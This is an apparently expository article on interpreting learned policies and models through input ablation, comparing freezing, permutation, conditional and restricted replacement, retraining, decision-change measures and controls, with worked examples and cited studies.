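An early use of this kind of test in reinforcement learning was to choose sensors. Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, searched for the set of observation channels that makes simulated robots quickest to learn to move. Their search adds channels in groups, keeps a group if training improves, and then removes unnecessary channels with a Dropout-Permutation Test.

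The test runs in closed loop. It measures a policy's reward over normal episodes, then measures it again with one channel replaced by random values. A large fall means the policy needed the channel. If the reward stays the same or rises, the channel is a candidate for removal. The paper explains the method clearly, but its printed algorithm has a sign error. The formula gives the most important channels the lowest scores, and the algorithm then removes channels with low scores.

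The test replaces each reading with a random value from the range that the channel covered during training, so it isn't a permutation, despite its name. That range includes readings from early in training, when the robot was still falling over. If every value in the range is equally likely, extreme readings become much more common than in normal operation. For a normally distributed input with variance 1 and a range of −3 to 3, the replacement has a variance of 3. If a linear policy gives that input a weight of β, its mean squared action change is then 4β², compared with 2β² for a permutation.

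Kim and Ha trained a separate policy for the test, with dropout on its inputs. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the inputs during training, so the policy learns not to depend too heavily on any one of them. They argue that without dropout, the test is too sensitive to each channel, and harmful channels are hard to pick out.

They tried the test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. They deliberately included the robot's horizontal position as an input. It slows learning and has little bearing on how to hop. The table gives the reward before and after they randomised that input.

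| Dropout rate | Normal reward | Reward with random horizontal position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 688 | 1,010 | +47% |
| 0.10 | 1,051 | 1,451 | +38% |
| 0.05 | 1,138 | 1,316 | +16% |
| 0.01 | 2,685 | 983 | −63% |

At the three higher dropout rates, the policy did better with random positions than with true ones, so the test result correctly indicates that the position channel is harmful. At a rate of 0.01, the policy lost most of its reward under the same replacement, so position appears essential. Kim and Ha chose a rate of 0.10. They don't report the spread of these averages, but the reversal is large.

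Testing the policy with 0.10 dropout suits the design of an observation space, where the aim is to find channels that a new policy could do without. But to find out what a particular finished policy relies on, the experimenter has to test that policy. The policy with 0.10 dropout earned only 39% of the reward of the policy with 0.01 dropout, and the two evidently used position differently. The policy with 0.01 dropout depended on a channel that the task doesn't require.

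Kim and Ha also replaced channels one at a time, even though some were related. Four of their channels are entries of a matrix that describes how the robot's body is tilted. Two of those entries are the sine of the same angle with opposite signs, so randomising one makes it inconsistent with the other. At a dropout rate of 0.10, randomising either entry lowered the reward by about a quarter. Removing all information about the tilt could have a much larger effect, because each test left the other entry and a direct reading of the angle in place.

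### Exchanging reward histories between gamblers

In most permutation tests, nobody knows how strongly the model should respond. Xie avoided this problem by generating the choices himself. His simulated gamblers pick one of four options in each of 200 rounds while the average payoffs drift. Each gambler keeps a running estimate of every option's reward. In the version with no habit of repeating or avoiding the last choice, the gambler picks the option with the highest estimate 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

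Xie then assigned each of 250 test gamblers another gambler as a donor. Every model received the gambler's actual choices and the donor's entire sequence of rewards in its original order. He scored predictions of the last 50 rounds, averaged the scores over 20 such assignments, and used the same assignments for the true rule and every fitted model.

The true rule's average prediction error rose from 0.356 nats with the genuine rewards to 2.423 nats with a donor's rewards. The rule gives its favourite option a probability of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025, so its average error determines how often the gambler chose the favourite. That rate fell from about 92% of rounds to about 35%, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

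None of the neural networks came close to this response. The fine-tuned language model's rise was 0.194 nats. For the two networks trained from scratch, the rise was 0.458 nats for a recurrent network and 0.084 nats for a transformer, the architecture behind language models.

A rise in error can hide changes in opposite directions, so Xie also compared the probabilities themselves. For each option, he subtracted the change in the true rule's probability after the exchange from the change in the model's. The response error is half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over rounds. It is zero when the model's probabilities change exactly as the rule's do.

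| Model | Prediction error with genuine rewards (nats) | Response error |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.356 | 0 |
| Language model | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| Recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple learning model | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The simple learning model updates its estimate of the chosen option after each reward, with one learning rate for all gamblers. It predicts choices worst, but its response is closest to the true rule's, probably partly because its structure resembles the rule's. In another task, gamblers explored a grid of 25 squares where nearby squares had similar rewards. There the language model predicted choices better than the simple model, and its response was also closer to the true rule's, with an error of 0.368 against 0.487. The ranking by response error therefore depends on the task, and Xie trained the language model only once in each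 condition.

The true rule's error rises so much partly because the donor rewards are false information. If a donor earned 80 points from the third option in a round when the recipient chose the first, the rule credits those 80 points to the first. In a separate set of gamblers, setting every reward to 50 raised the rule's error by 1.043 nats, about half the 2.060 for donor rewards. The rule is the same in both cases, so neither increase directly measures how much the gamblers cared about rewards.

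The result also depends on how many rewards are replaced. Xie compared replacing all earlier rewards, only the latest one, and only those from round 151 onwards, and warns against treating the effect of a single reward as the effect of the whole history. The gamblers' learning rates average 0.25, so on average one new reward moves the estimate for one option a quarter of the way towards that reward, and the rest of the estimate still comes from genuine rewards. The same problem arises with a policy that has memory when the experimenter permutes a sensor at only one step.

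## Correlated inputs and observations that never occur

Suppose a policy receives a robot's speed and its last four positions. If an experimenter freezes the positions at a past value, the policy may receive a speed of two metres per second alongside four identical positions. Permuting the speed can create the same contradiction by giving a stationary robot a speed recorded from a running one. No working robot produces such an observation, so it won't have appeared in the policy's training.

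For the linear policy's observations, we can calculate how far the replaced inputs stray from real ones. Let x and z be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9. The best guess of x from z is 0.9z, and real readings deviate from this guess with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The table counts a deviation as extreme if it exceeds three times the standard deviation of the real readings' deviations.

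| Value of x | Variance of x − 0.9z | Share of extreme deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Real reading | 0.19 | 0.3% |
| Frozen at the mean | 0.81 | 15% |
| Permuted | 1.81 | 33% |

Freezing at the mean does less harm here because the mean is in the middle of the data. Freezing x at 3 would make 97% of the deviations extreme.

### Why the policy's response is extrapolation

Training adjusts a network's weights according to its outputs on the observations it receives. On other observations, the network extrapolates. Its outputs then depend on its structure, its starting weights and chance events during training, and they can be sensible or erratic.

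In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) explain why real observations can't determine a policy's ablation effects. Correlated inputs obey constraints. For example, apart from sensor noise, the robot's speed equals its change in position divided by the time between readings, so the difference between the two is zero on every real observation. Adding any multiple of this difference to the policy's output changes no real decision. On a permuted observation the difference is not zero, so policies that always act identically in practice can have very different ablation effects.

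Replacing inputs may force a policy trained by imitation to extrapolate more often than one trained by reinforcement learning. Imitation trains a policy only on observations the demonstrators encountered. Reinforcement learning usually covers a wider range of observations than the final policy produces, because the policy acts clumsily early in training.

### Simulations of unrestricted permutation

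Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, measured the consequences for supervised models. They generated 2,000 observations of ten inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and computed the outcome as

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise.

They then fitted linear regressions, random forests and small neural networks with 20 hidden units, and ranked the inputs by permutation. When all the inputs were independent, the rankings from all three kinds of model matched the true coefficients. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked both above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear regressions still gave the correct order.

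More data reduced the error but did not eliminate it. In a version where x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, their correct average rank was 4, counting from the least important input. With strong correlation, their estimated average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 observations.

A simpler simulation shows how this happens. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The 200 training points lay along a diagonal, while the permuted points filled the whole square, including two nearly empty corners. A forest predicts by averaging nearby training points, which for a point in one of these corners come from one end of the diagonal or the other. Changing x₂ alone could therefore change the prediction. The networks behaved less systematically, and across 100 of them the predictions varied far more in these corners than along the diagonal.

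A similar check is to compare policies trained from different random seeds. If they choose nearly the same actions on real observations but respond very differently to a permuted group, training left much of the response undetermined.

These results don't transfer directly to a test of one policy. Hooker and colleagues wanted to estimate how much each input matters to the true outcome. They distinguish this from a "model audit", which takes the trained model as given, as a policy test does. If a policy brakes hard when it receives a high speed and four identical positions, the permutation test measures that reaction correctly, but the reaction may have little to do with any decision the policy normally makes.

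### Conditional replacement

Conditional replacement avoids most of these contradictions by drawing the group's new values from those that are plausible given the other inputs.

The test runs like a permutation test, except that a fitted model supplies the new values instead of a donor.

1. Using the saved observations, fit a model that predicts the distribution of the group from the inputs outside it. Check the model on episodes that it wasn't fitted to.
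2. For each saved observation, draw new values for the group from this distribution.
3. Run the policy again and compare the actions, averaging over repeated draws.

If the fitted model is correct, the counterfactual distribution p(x_G | x_rest) × p(x_rest) is the distribution of real observations. For the robot, the model would learn to draw speeds near zero when the four positions are identical.

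In the linear policy a = βx + γz, suppose x and z are normally distributed. Given z, the real x has mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². The replacement x′ is an independent draw from the same distribution, so x′ − x has mean zero and variance 2(1 − ρ²). The action changes by β(x′ − x), which gives

mean squared action change = 2β²(1 − ρ²).

Hooker and colleagues prove a matching result for linear regressions. When x and z are uncorrelated, drawing x given z has an effect of 2β², the same as permuting x. The effect falls to 1.5β² when ρ is 0.5, to 0.38β² when ρ is 0.9, and to 0.04β² when ρ is 0.99. When x and z are exact copies, the effect is zero because every draw returns the original value of x.

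The policy's weight on x is β however strong the correlation is, so if the sensor for x failed, the actions would change as much as they would with no correlation. A conditional effect of zero therefore doesn't mean that the policy ignores the group.

The result also depends on the fitted model. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the model predicts the mean of x given z correctly but estimates its remaining variance as 0.38 instead of 0.19. The measured effect is then 0.57β² instead of 0.38β². If the model included no relationship between x and z, the test would become an ordinary permutation.

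For a policy with memory, the draws must also change smoothly from step to step, so the experimenter would have to draw the group's whole history given the whole history of the other inputs.

### Restricted permutations

Modelling a full conditional distribution is hard when there are many inputs. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (April 2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues propose a simpler method for supervised models, which is to shuffle only the part of an input that the other inputs don't predict.

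1. Rank the values of each input and convert each rank to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution, called a normal score.
2. Predict the tested input's score from the scores of the other inputs, and save the prediction errors.
3. Shuffle these errors among the observations.
4. Add each shuffled error to the prediction, and convert the sum back to the input's original units.

An older method shuffles prediction errors without the normal scores, which can push values outside their possible range. Using the scores keeps every new value within the range of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the altered observations follow the original distribution if the normal scores are jointly normal. A foot-contact sensor that reads only 0 or 1 would not meet this condition.

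They tested the method on Hooker and colleagues' ten-input formula, again with 2,000 observations. Under the true formula, the correct conditional score for x₁ and x₂ falls from 0.1667 when they are independent to 0.0332 when their correlation is 0.9. The lower score is a fifth of the original, close to the 19% that 1 − ρ² gives for normally distributed inputs. Restricted permutation gave scores close to the correct ones for linear regressions and neural networks, while the scores for random forests varied more.

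Unrestricted permutation gave x₁ and x₂ about the same importance scores in these networks as it would have if the two inputs were independent. It had overrated both inputs in the networks of Hooker and colleagues, so the amount of harmful extrapolation evidently depends on how the network is built and trained. The networks in the newer experiment explained about 99% of the variance in new data.

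The drop was much larger for the Boston Housing data, which describe house values in 506 districts. For a linear regression that included products of inputs, permuting the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, while restricted permutation raised it by only 0.72. A related method, which uses artificial inputs called knockoffs that imitate the correlations of the real ones, raised it by 54. The results of these two conditional methods differ by a factor of 75, so the choice of method can matter a great deal.

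Bad extrapolation doesn't explain all of the drop from unrestricted to restricted permutation. A linear policy follows the same formula everywhere, yet its effect still falls from 2β² to 0.38β² when ρ is 0.9, because the conditional draws stay closer to the real values. The housing regression gives stronger evidence of bad extrapolation. The variance of house values is only about 84, so the model's errors on permuted records were far worse than those from always guessing the average. For a neural network trained on the same data, the score for highway access was about four times as high without the restriction. Correlation alone could explain that ratio, since a linear model gives the same one when the other inputs predict 75% of an input's variance.

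### Marginal or conditional replacement

Researchers disagree about which kind of replacement measures an input's importance. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement, which draws new values without regard to the other inputs, as permutation does. They argue that although observing a high z makes a high x more likely, setting z to a high value inside the program gives no information about x. An experimenter who holds z fixed and replaces x should therefore draw x from its marginal distribution.

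They give the example of a function that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, where the two inputs are always equal. Suppose an experimenter keeps x₂ and draws x₁ from the values plausible given x₂. The draw always equals x₂, so the output does too. A conditional score therefore assigns importance to x₂, which the function never uses, while a marginal score assigns it none.

Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional scores on linear functions, where they took the correct credit for an input to be its weight times its difference from its mean. Marginal scores came closer to this standard, especially for inputs with a weight of zero. But the standard assumes that credit should follow the weights, which supporters of conditional scores dispute. The comparison also can't test for errors caused by observations that never occur, because a linear function follows the same rule on those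 observations as on any others.

Defenders of conditional replacement want results about inputs that actually occur. Frye and colleagues call marginal replacement a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" because it evaluates a network on kinds of input it was not trained on. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many black pixels as dogs. Blacking out parts of a dog picture would then measure this tendency along with the importance of the missing parts. Freezing a robot's camera at an all-black frame could cause the same problem.

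Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data and had similar conditional scores, but its marginal score for sex was zero. They conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias.

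Both kinds of score seem to have described the penalised network correctly. It had largely stopped using the entry for sex, as the marginal score indicates, but was getting the same information from other entries, such as marital status or occupation. That information matters more for an audit of discrimination, while the marginal score is the useful one for predicting what happens when someone changes only the entry for sex.

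Deliberately manipulated models are a harder case for defenders of marginal replacement. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work that built models whose predictions on real data depended only on sensitive inputs such as race. The models behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations that marginal replacement creates, so the marginal scores gave race no weight.

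Some tasks allow a replacement that avoids the dispute. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) studied supervised models that predict where a target pedestrian or vehicle will go next. To test whether a model used a neighbour's movements, the researchers removed the neighbour, which still left an ordinary street scene. On three common benchmarks, the models relied on the target's own past movement and not on its neighbours. This method fits the causal argument of Janzing, a co-author, because the removal doesn't depend on what else is in the scene. The same test would work for a policy that receives a list of nearby objects, but a speed reading that a policy needs at every step couldn't be removed this way.

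### A policy with two redundant sensors

Each side is partly right, as a policy with two identical sensors shows. Let x and z be readings of a robot's speed from two sensors that always agree, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The right action equals the speed. Training determines only that the weights on x and z add up to 1, so all four policies in the table act identically in normal operation. The table's numbers are mean squared changes in the action.

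| Policy | Permute x | Replace x conditionally | Permute x and z together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a = z | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| a = 0.5x + 0.5z | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| a = 10x − 9z | 200 | 0 | 2 |

An engineer who plans to unplug the sensor for x needs to know which of the four policies is running. Permuting x distinguishes them, while conditional replacement gives zero for each. This supports Janzing and colleagues, since the policies compute different things and only a contradictory input can reveal the difference.

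*Null importance* (2026) counts an input as causally irrelevant only if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged, regardless of how the input correlates with others. If the outcome is the policy's action, x is irrelevant under this definition in the policy a = z and relevant in the other three policies.

Defenders of conditional replacement can answer that the value of 200 applies to a robot whose sensors disagree, which never happens while both work. All four policies slowed down because the speed was high, so the value of 200 does not explain why the robot slowed down on a particular run.

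Whether an observation can occur depends partly on deployment, because sensors fail. A stuck speed sensor, for example, produces readings that contradict the other inputs, and conditional replacement excludes such contradictions.

Real sensors also disagree slightly even when they work. If the correlation is 0.99, replacing x conditionally gives 0.04 for the policy a = x and about 4 for a = 10x − 9z. These small disagreements are enough to reveal the extreme weights if the conditional model captures the disagreements accurately.

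Permuting both sensors together gives 2 for every policy, correctly showing that all four depend on speed. So before testing a group, it is worth checking how well the remaining inputs predict it. If they predict it almost perfectly, the experimenter can add the redundant inputs to the group and report the combined result beside the separate ones.

### Retraining without the group

Retraining without a group shows whether the task requires that group, but not whether the existing policy uses it. In the example with two sensors, a new policy trained without x would learn a = z and perform equally well, so x would score zero even if the original policy read only x.

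The linear case shows how this relates to conditional replacement. Suppose a demonstrator acts according to βx + γz, and a new policy learns to imitate these actions from z alone. Its best guess of x is ρz, so it learns the action (γ + βρ)z. The remaining error is β(x − ρz), which gives

mean squared error after retraining = β²(1 − ρ²).

This is half the effect of conditional replacement. The other half comes from the random draw, which adds its own deviation from ρz.

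Frye and colleagues found a similar agreement in survey data on drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD, with the person's use of ten other drugs as inputs, then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of inputs. Scores based on the gains from retraining matched the conditional scores of the original forest. They show that the match should hold when a model reproduces the true probabilities, so it is not guaranteed for a policy that uses its inputs poorly.

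Marginal permutation scores can differ sharply from scores obtained by retraining the model. Hooker and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs, and temperature ranked as important when they permuted it without retraining. When they trained a new forest on the permuted data, temperature ranked as quite unimportant, probably because other inputs such as the month carry much of the same information.

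Permuting a group before retraining keeps the number of inputs the same, so the old and new models are equally complex. But Hooker and colleagues also found that this can make useless inputs appear significant. They included inputs that had a correlation of 0.7 with real predictors but added no information about the outcome. At the 5% level, such inputs should test as significant about 5% of the time. The rate was often much higher with permuted replacements but stayed near 5% with conditional draws. They therefore recommend both drawing the replacements conditionally and retraining.

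In reinforcement learning, retraining a policy without an input also changes how it explores and which observations it encounters. Removing the input can make learning easier or harder. Kim and Ha's hopping robot learned more slowly when its horizontal position was an input, although a policy could in principle learn to ignore it. A change in return after retraining can therefore come from the training process as well as the missing information, and separating the two requires many training runs.

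## Reading the two tests side by side on one policy

Freezing an input group and then permuting it gives two results for the same policy. These results depend on how the experimenter measures a changed decision, and some measures change which of two replacements appears to have the larger effect.

### Measures of a changed decision

Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.9 and coasts with probability 0.1, and a replacement changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Braking is still the more likely action, so the flip rate is zero. In another state, the replacement changes the probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. This counts as a flip, although the policy behaves almost exactly as before.

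The flip rate also depends on how often the policy takes each action. If a policy brakes on 2% of steps, permuting all its inputs together flips only 3.9% of decisions (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). A flip rate of 3% is large for this policy but small for one that brakes half the time, so it helps to report the rate separately for each original action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) gives an example of an input that matters much more to a policy's "load" action than to its actions on average.

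For a stochastic policy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distribution of actions before and after the replacement:

KL = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / p′(a)),

where p(a) is the original probability of action a and p′(a) is the new one. The change from 0.9 to 0.6 gives 0.226 nats, and the change from 0.51 to 0.49 gives 0.0008 nats, so the divergence ranks the two cases the opposite way from the flip rate. It takes no account of how similar two actions are. For the spacecraft, moving probability from a thrust of 0.1 to zero counts as much as moving it to −0.1. The divergence is also infinite if an action that was possible before has a new probability of zero, which makes it useless for deterministic policies.

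A divergence can rise just because the policy has become more or less confident. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, addressed this in image classifiers by also recording the correct label's rank among all labels. Multiplying all the raw outputs by the same positive number changes the network's confidence but not the rank. For a policy, the equivalent is the new rank of the action it originally preferred.

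For continuous actions, the mean squared action change can include differences that don't affect the robot's movement. If the network's output rises from 3 to 5 and the motor treats everything above 1 as 1, the squared change is 4 but the robot moves as before. Comparing actions after applying the limit avoids this, but the measure still gives a two-degree change in steering the same weight on an empty road as beside a barrier.

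The policy's own value estimate can weight changes by their consequences. A network trained with deep Q-learning outputs an estimate Q(o, a) of the future reward for each action a, given the observation o. If the policy chooses a from the real observation and a′ after the replacement, then

value loss = Q(o, a) − Q(o, a′).

Both terms use the real observation. If the second term used the altered observation, feeding the spacecraft a false count of 90 inspected points could produce a large loss with no change in thrust, because the expected further reward would be small.

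The value loss is small when two actions are nearly equally good, but it carries over any errors in the value estimates. If the network underestimates the danger of a collision, a flip that causes one may show only a small loss. The estimate also assumes that the policy acts normally after the changed decision, so it doesn't measure the effect of a sensor that stays broken. Many policies also have no value estimate for each action. PPO normally estimates only the value of the situation, and imitation training usually produces no value estimate.

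Low-resolution records can hide changes under any of these measures. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the commands sent to a simulator and compared the resulting low-resolution images. Shuffling the commands left 41.53% of image pairs identical, and replacing them with their mean left 57.93% identical. Shuffling did change positions, but the median change was less than a thousandth of a pixel.

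### A threshold policy

We can calculate the flip rates of a simple policy exactly. Suppose the policy acts if its score, x + z, is above 0 and otherwise does nothing, where x and z are standard normal inputs with correlation ρ. Replacing x with x′ changes the score to x′ + z, and the decision flips if the two scores have opposite signs.

If both scores are jointly normal with mean zero, and r is the correlation between them, then

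flip rate = arccos(r) / π.

To see why, we can scale both scores to variance 1. Each pair of scores can then be treated as a random point from a round cloud centred on the origin, measured along two axes an angle θ apart, where cos θ = r. Each score changes sign at the line through the origin perpendicular to its axis. These two lines also cross at angle θ, so the scores have opposite signs in two opposite wedges of angle θ. Together the wedges take up 2θ of the circle's 2π, so they contain a share θ/π of the points.

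It remains to find r for each replacement. The original score has variance 2 + 2ρ.

- Freezing x at its mean leaves z as the score. It has variance 1 and covariance 1 + ρ with the original score, so r = (1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2).
- Permuting x gives a new score with variance 2, because x′ is independent of z. The covariance is still 1 + ρ, so r = √(1 + ρ)/2.
- Conditional replacement gives a new score with the same variance as the original. The covariance between x′ and x is ρ², which makes the covariance between the scores 1 + 2ρ + ρ² = (1 + ρ)², so r = (1 + ρ)/2.

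With uncorrelated inputs, for example, freezing gives r = 0.707. The angle is 45 degrees, a quarter of 180, so 25% of decisions flip.

| Correlation of x and z | Freeze x at its mean | Permute x | Replace x conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 10.2% | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.99 | 2.3% | 25.1% | 3.2% |

Permuting flips 1.3 times as many decisions as freezing when the correlation is 0, 2.6 times as many when it is 0.8, and 11 times as many when it is 0.99. So no fixed factor converts one test's flip rate into the other's. The mean squared change in the score, however, is always twice as large for permuting, as in the linear policy.

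The choice of measure also affects which replacement appears stronger. At a correlation of 0.8, the mean squared change in the score is 1 for freezing and 0.72 for conditional replacement, yet conditional replacement flips more decisions. When x and z usually have the same sign, freezing x at zero mostly moves the score towards zero without crossing it, while conditional replacement moves it across zero more often.

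As the correlation approaches 1, the flip rate approaches zero for freezing but 25% for permuting. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) treats this as a fault in permutation importance, because an input's score can stay above zero even when another input makes it redundant. But the policy really does make different decisions when given contradictory inputs, so whether those flips matter depends on the purpose of the test.

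The result of freezing also depends on the constant. If the experimenter freezes x at 3, the policy almost always acts, so about 50% of decisions flip regardless of the correlation. The arccosine formula doesn't apply here because the new score has a mean of 3.

Raw magnitudes from the two tests are not comparable, and dividing each by the effect of replacing every input doesn't make them so. Freezing both inputs at their means flips half the decisions, and so does permuting them together. At a correlation of 0.8, freezing x therefore has 20% of the effect of freezing both inputs, while permuting x has 53% of the effect of permuting both. It is safer to rank several groups within each test and then compare the rankings, using the same measure throughout.

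### Combinations of large and small effects

If freezing and permuting both have large effects, the policy often depends on values that vary in normal operation. The threshold policy with uncorrelated inputs is an example, since the sign of x + z often depends on x. But large weights that normally cancel can give the same result, as in the earlier policy a = 10x − 9z, where x and z come from two identical speed sensors. Freezing x at its mean gives a mean squared action change of 100, half the effect of permuting it, but freezing both sensors gives only 1.

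When freezing a group has a large effect and permuting it has a small one, the constant is usually far from the group's normal values. Suppose a voltage reading stays near 20, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a linear policy gives it a weight of β. Freezing it at zero gives a mean squared action change of β²(0.1² + 20²), or about 400β². Permuting it gives 2β² × 0.1², or 0.02β², which is 20,000 times smaller. An engineer worried about a loose wire that makes the voltage read zero needs the larger figure. But the voltage explains very little of how the policy's actions vary from moment to moment, and freezing it at its mean would give only 0.01β².

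Permuting an input can also have a larger effect than freezing it, because freezing can leave another input to determine the action. In the threshold policy with a correlation of 0.99, x contributes nothing once it is frozen at zero, but z nearly always has the right sign. A permuted x has the wrong sign half the time and can outweigh z. Freezing also has little effect when the constant is correct. If a robot's goal stays fixed throughout an episode, holding the goal input at its first reading changes nothing, while permuting it between episodes sends the robot to the wrong place.

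When both effects are small, the policy may ignore the group, or it may get the same information from other inputs. Suppose an aircraft's policy uses the median of three altimeters that normally agree. Freezing or permuting one altimeter doesn't change the median, because the other two still agree. Replacing two altimeters with readings from the same donor makes the median equal the donor's altitude. If the readings are scaled to variance 1 and the action equals the median, the mean squared action change rises from 0 to 2.

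In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied such backups inside GPT-2-small as it completed sentences with a person's name. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing three main components reduced this gap by only 0.28 because eight others compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

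They solve this by measuring each component's effect before and after removing the main ones, and looking for components whose effect grows. The same procedure works for a policy's inputs. The experimenter replaces one group throughout, then measures how much the decisions change after also replacing a second group. If the second group's effect grows, that suggests it can stand in for the first.

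### Pruning and permutation in two medical policies

In 2026, Gross published two studies that apply pruning and permutation to the same policy. Both use COOL-MC, a program that gives the policy the initial state of a simulated environment and records every state that the chosen action could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Another program, Storm, computes the exact probability of an outcome from this chain. After cutting an input's weights, Gross builds the chain again, because the policy may choose different actions, which can lead to different states.

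Under the sepsis policy that Gross examined, patients survive with probability 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in that simulation. The worst possible policy gives a probability of 0.633, so cutting an input can lower survival by at most about 24 percentage points.

Both methods rank the previous four hours' fluid first, even though pruning measured survival and permutation measured changes in treatment. They may still rank the other 46 inputs differently. The two tests also insert different false information. If the network receives the fluid amount without rescaling, pruning makes every patient appear to have had no recent fluid, while permutation gives each patient an amount from another state.

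The methods agree less well for a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire within five days, so the policy must avoid both running out and overstocking. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained the policy with PPO on eight inputs: the day of the week, the pending order, the current phase of the day, and five stock levels sorted by remaining shelf life. Within 200 steps, the stock has a 2.9% chance of running out and a 1.05% chance of reaching full capacity.

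To summarise the permutation results, Gross labelled each state with the input whose permutation most often changed the order, then computed the expected number of steps until each label first appeared. The table covers four of the inputs.

| Input | Effect of pruning on probability of running out | Effect of pruning on probability of full stock | Expected steps until permutation first ranks it top |
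|---|---|---|---|
| Stock with five days left | +1,048% | −3% | 10.7 |
| Stock with one day left | Slight fall | +37% | 0 |
| Day of the week | Slight fall | Negligible | 3.0 |
| Pending order | None | None | 9.5 |

Pruning the input for the freshest stock raises the probability of running out from 2.9% to about 33%, and pruning the input for stock with four days left raises it to about 29%. For overstocking, the input for the oldest stock has the largest effect instead, but pruning it raises the rate only from 1.05% to about 1.4%.

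Gross takes the permutation results to confirm that the age of the stock dominates the policy's decisions. The expected times only weakly support this, because they measure how soon an input first ranks top, not how often or by how much. The oldest stock has a time of zero because it ranks top in the initial state. The day of the week and the pending order also rank top in some states, although pruning them has little or no effect on either probability.

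Gross suggests that the policy can infer what it needs from the stock levels without the pending order. Another possible explanation is that the pending order is always zero when the policy places an order. In the first phase of each simulated day, the policy places an order. In the second, customers take platelets and the order joins the freshest stock. If the program then resets the pending order to zero, pruning it would change nothing, while permuting it could insert a non-zero value from the second phase. Permuting the pending order only among ordering decisions would test this explanation.

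It would also help to measure the same outcome for both methods. If each step uses a new random donor, the permuted policy takes each action in a given state with a fixed probability, equal to the share of donors that produce that action. Storm could therefore compute survival exactly for the permuted policy, as it does for the pruned one. Another study, *COOL-MC* (2026), applies the program to bridge maintenance but ranks inputs by gradients, so it does not compare pruning with permutation.

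### Controls

An ablation effect is easier to interpret next to the effects of replacements that shouldn't matter. Testing the code on a policy with known answers before running any of these helps catch errors. With two uncorrelated inputs, the threshold policy should give flip rates close to 25% for freezing and 33.3% for permuting. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports a similar check of a method that finds which step caused a language-model agent to fail. In an artificial task that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame and a third step almost none.

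With a stochastic policy, the experimenter should also draw a second action from the unchanged observation. If a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, two independent draws differ 48% of the time. If a replacement reverses those probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, an action drawn before it and one drawn after it differ 52% of the time, only 4 points more. The flip rate between sampled actions can therefore be high even when the probabilities stay the same, and it can hardly rise after a large change in them. Comparing the probabilities directly avoids both problems.

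Shah uses redrawing as a null intervention for whole runs, and warns that changing one random choice also changes the ones that follow. This can make an early step appear to matter when it has no bearing on the outcome. Some randomness remains even when a program always picks the most probable action. For example, language models on shared servers can give different outputs for the same input, partly because of how the server batches requests. Running the unchanged policy twice and counting how often its actions differ shows how much of the flip rate comes from this remaining randomness.

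Replacing an input group known to be irrelevant gives a baseline for the effect of replacement. The experimenter can create such a group by giving the policy extra inputs of random numbers before training. Training seldom reduces the weights on these inputs exactly to zero, so replacing them shows how large an effect useless inputs can have. The random group should have about the same number of values and the same spread as the group under test. An input that merely seems irrelevant to the task isn't a safe choice, since one of Kim and Ha's hopping policies depended heavily on its horizontal position.

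Comparing the chosen group with random groups of the same size shows whether it matters more than other inputs. The spacecraft's eleven inputs form 165 groups of three, few enough to test them all, but groups that include only part of the arrow would inflate the baseline.

Groups with the same number of inputs can disturb a policy by very different amounts. Gong and colleagues therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three components and kept the 16 that best matched the original three in depth and in their effects on the model's output. They then scored how well removing each set exposed the known backups. A score of 1 would mean that every backup ranked above every other component, and 0.5 is expected by chance. The matched sets averaged 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the original three, so disturbing the model by a similar amount was not enough to reveal the backups.

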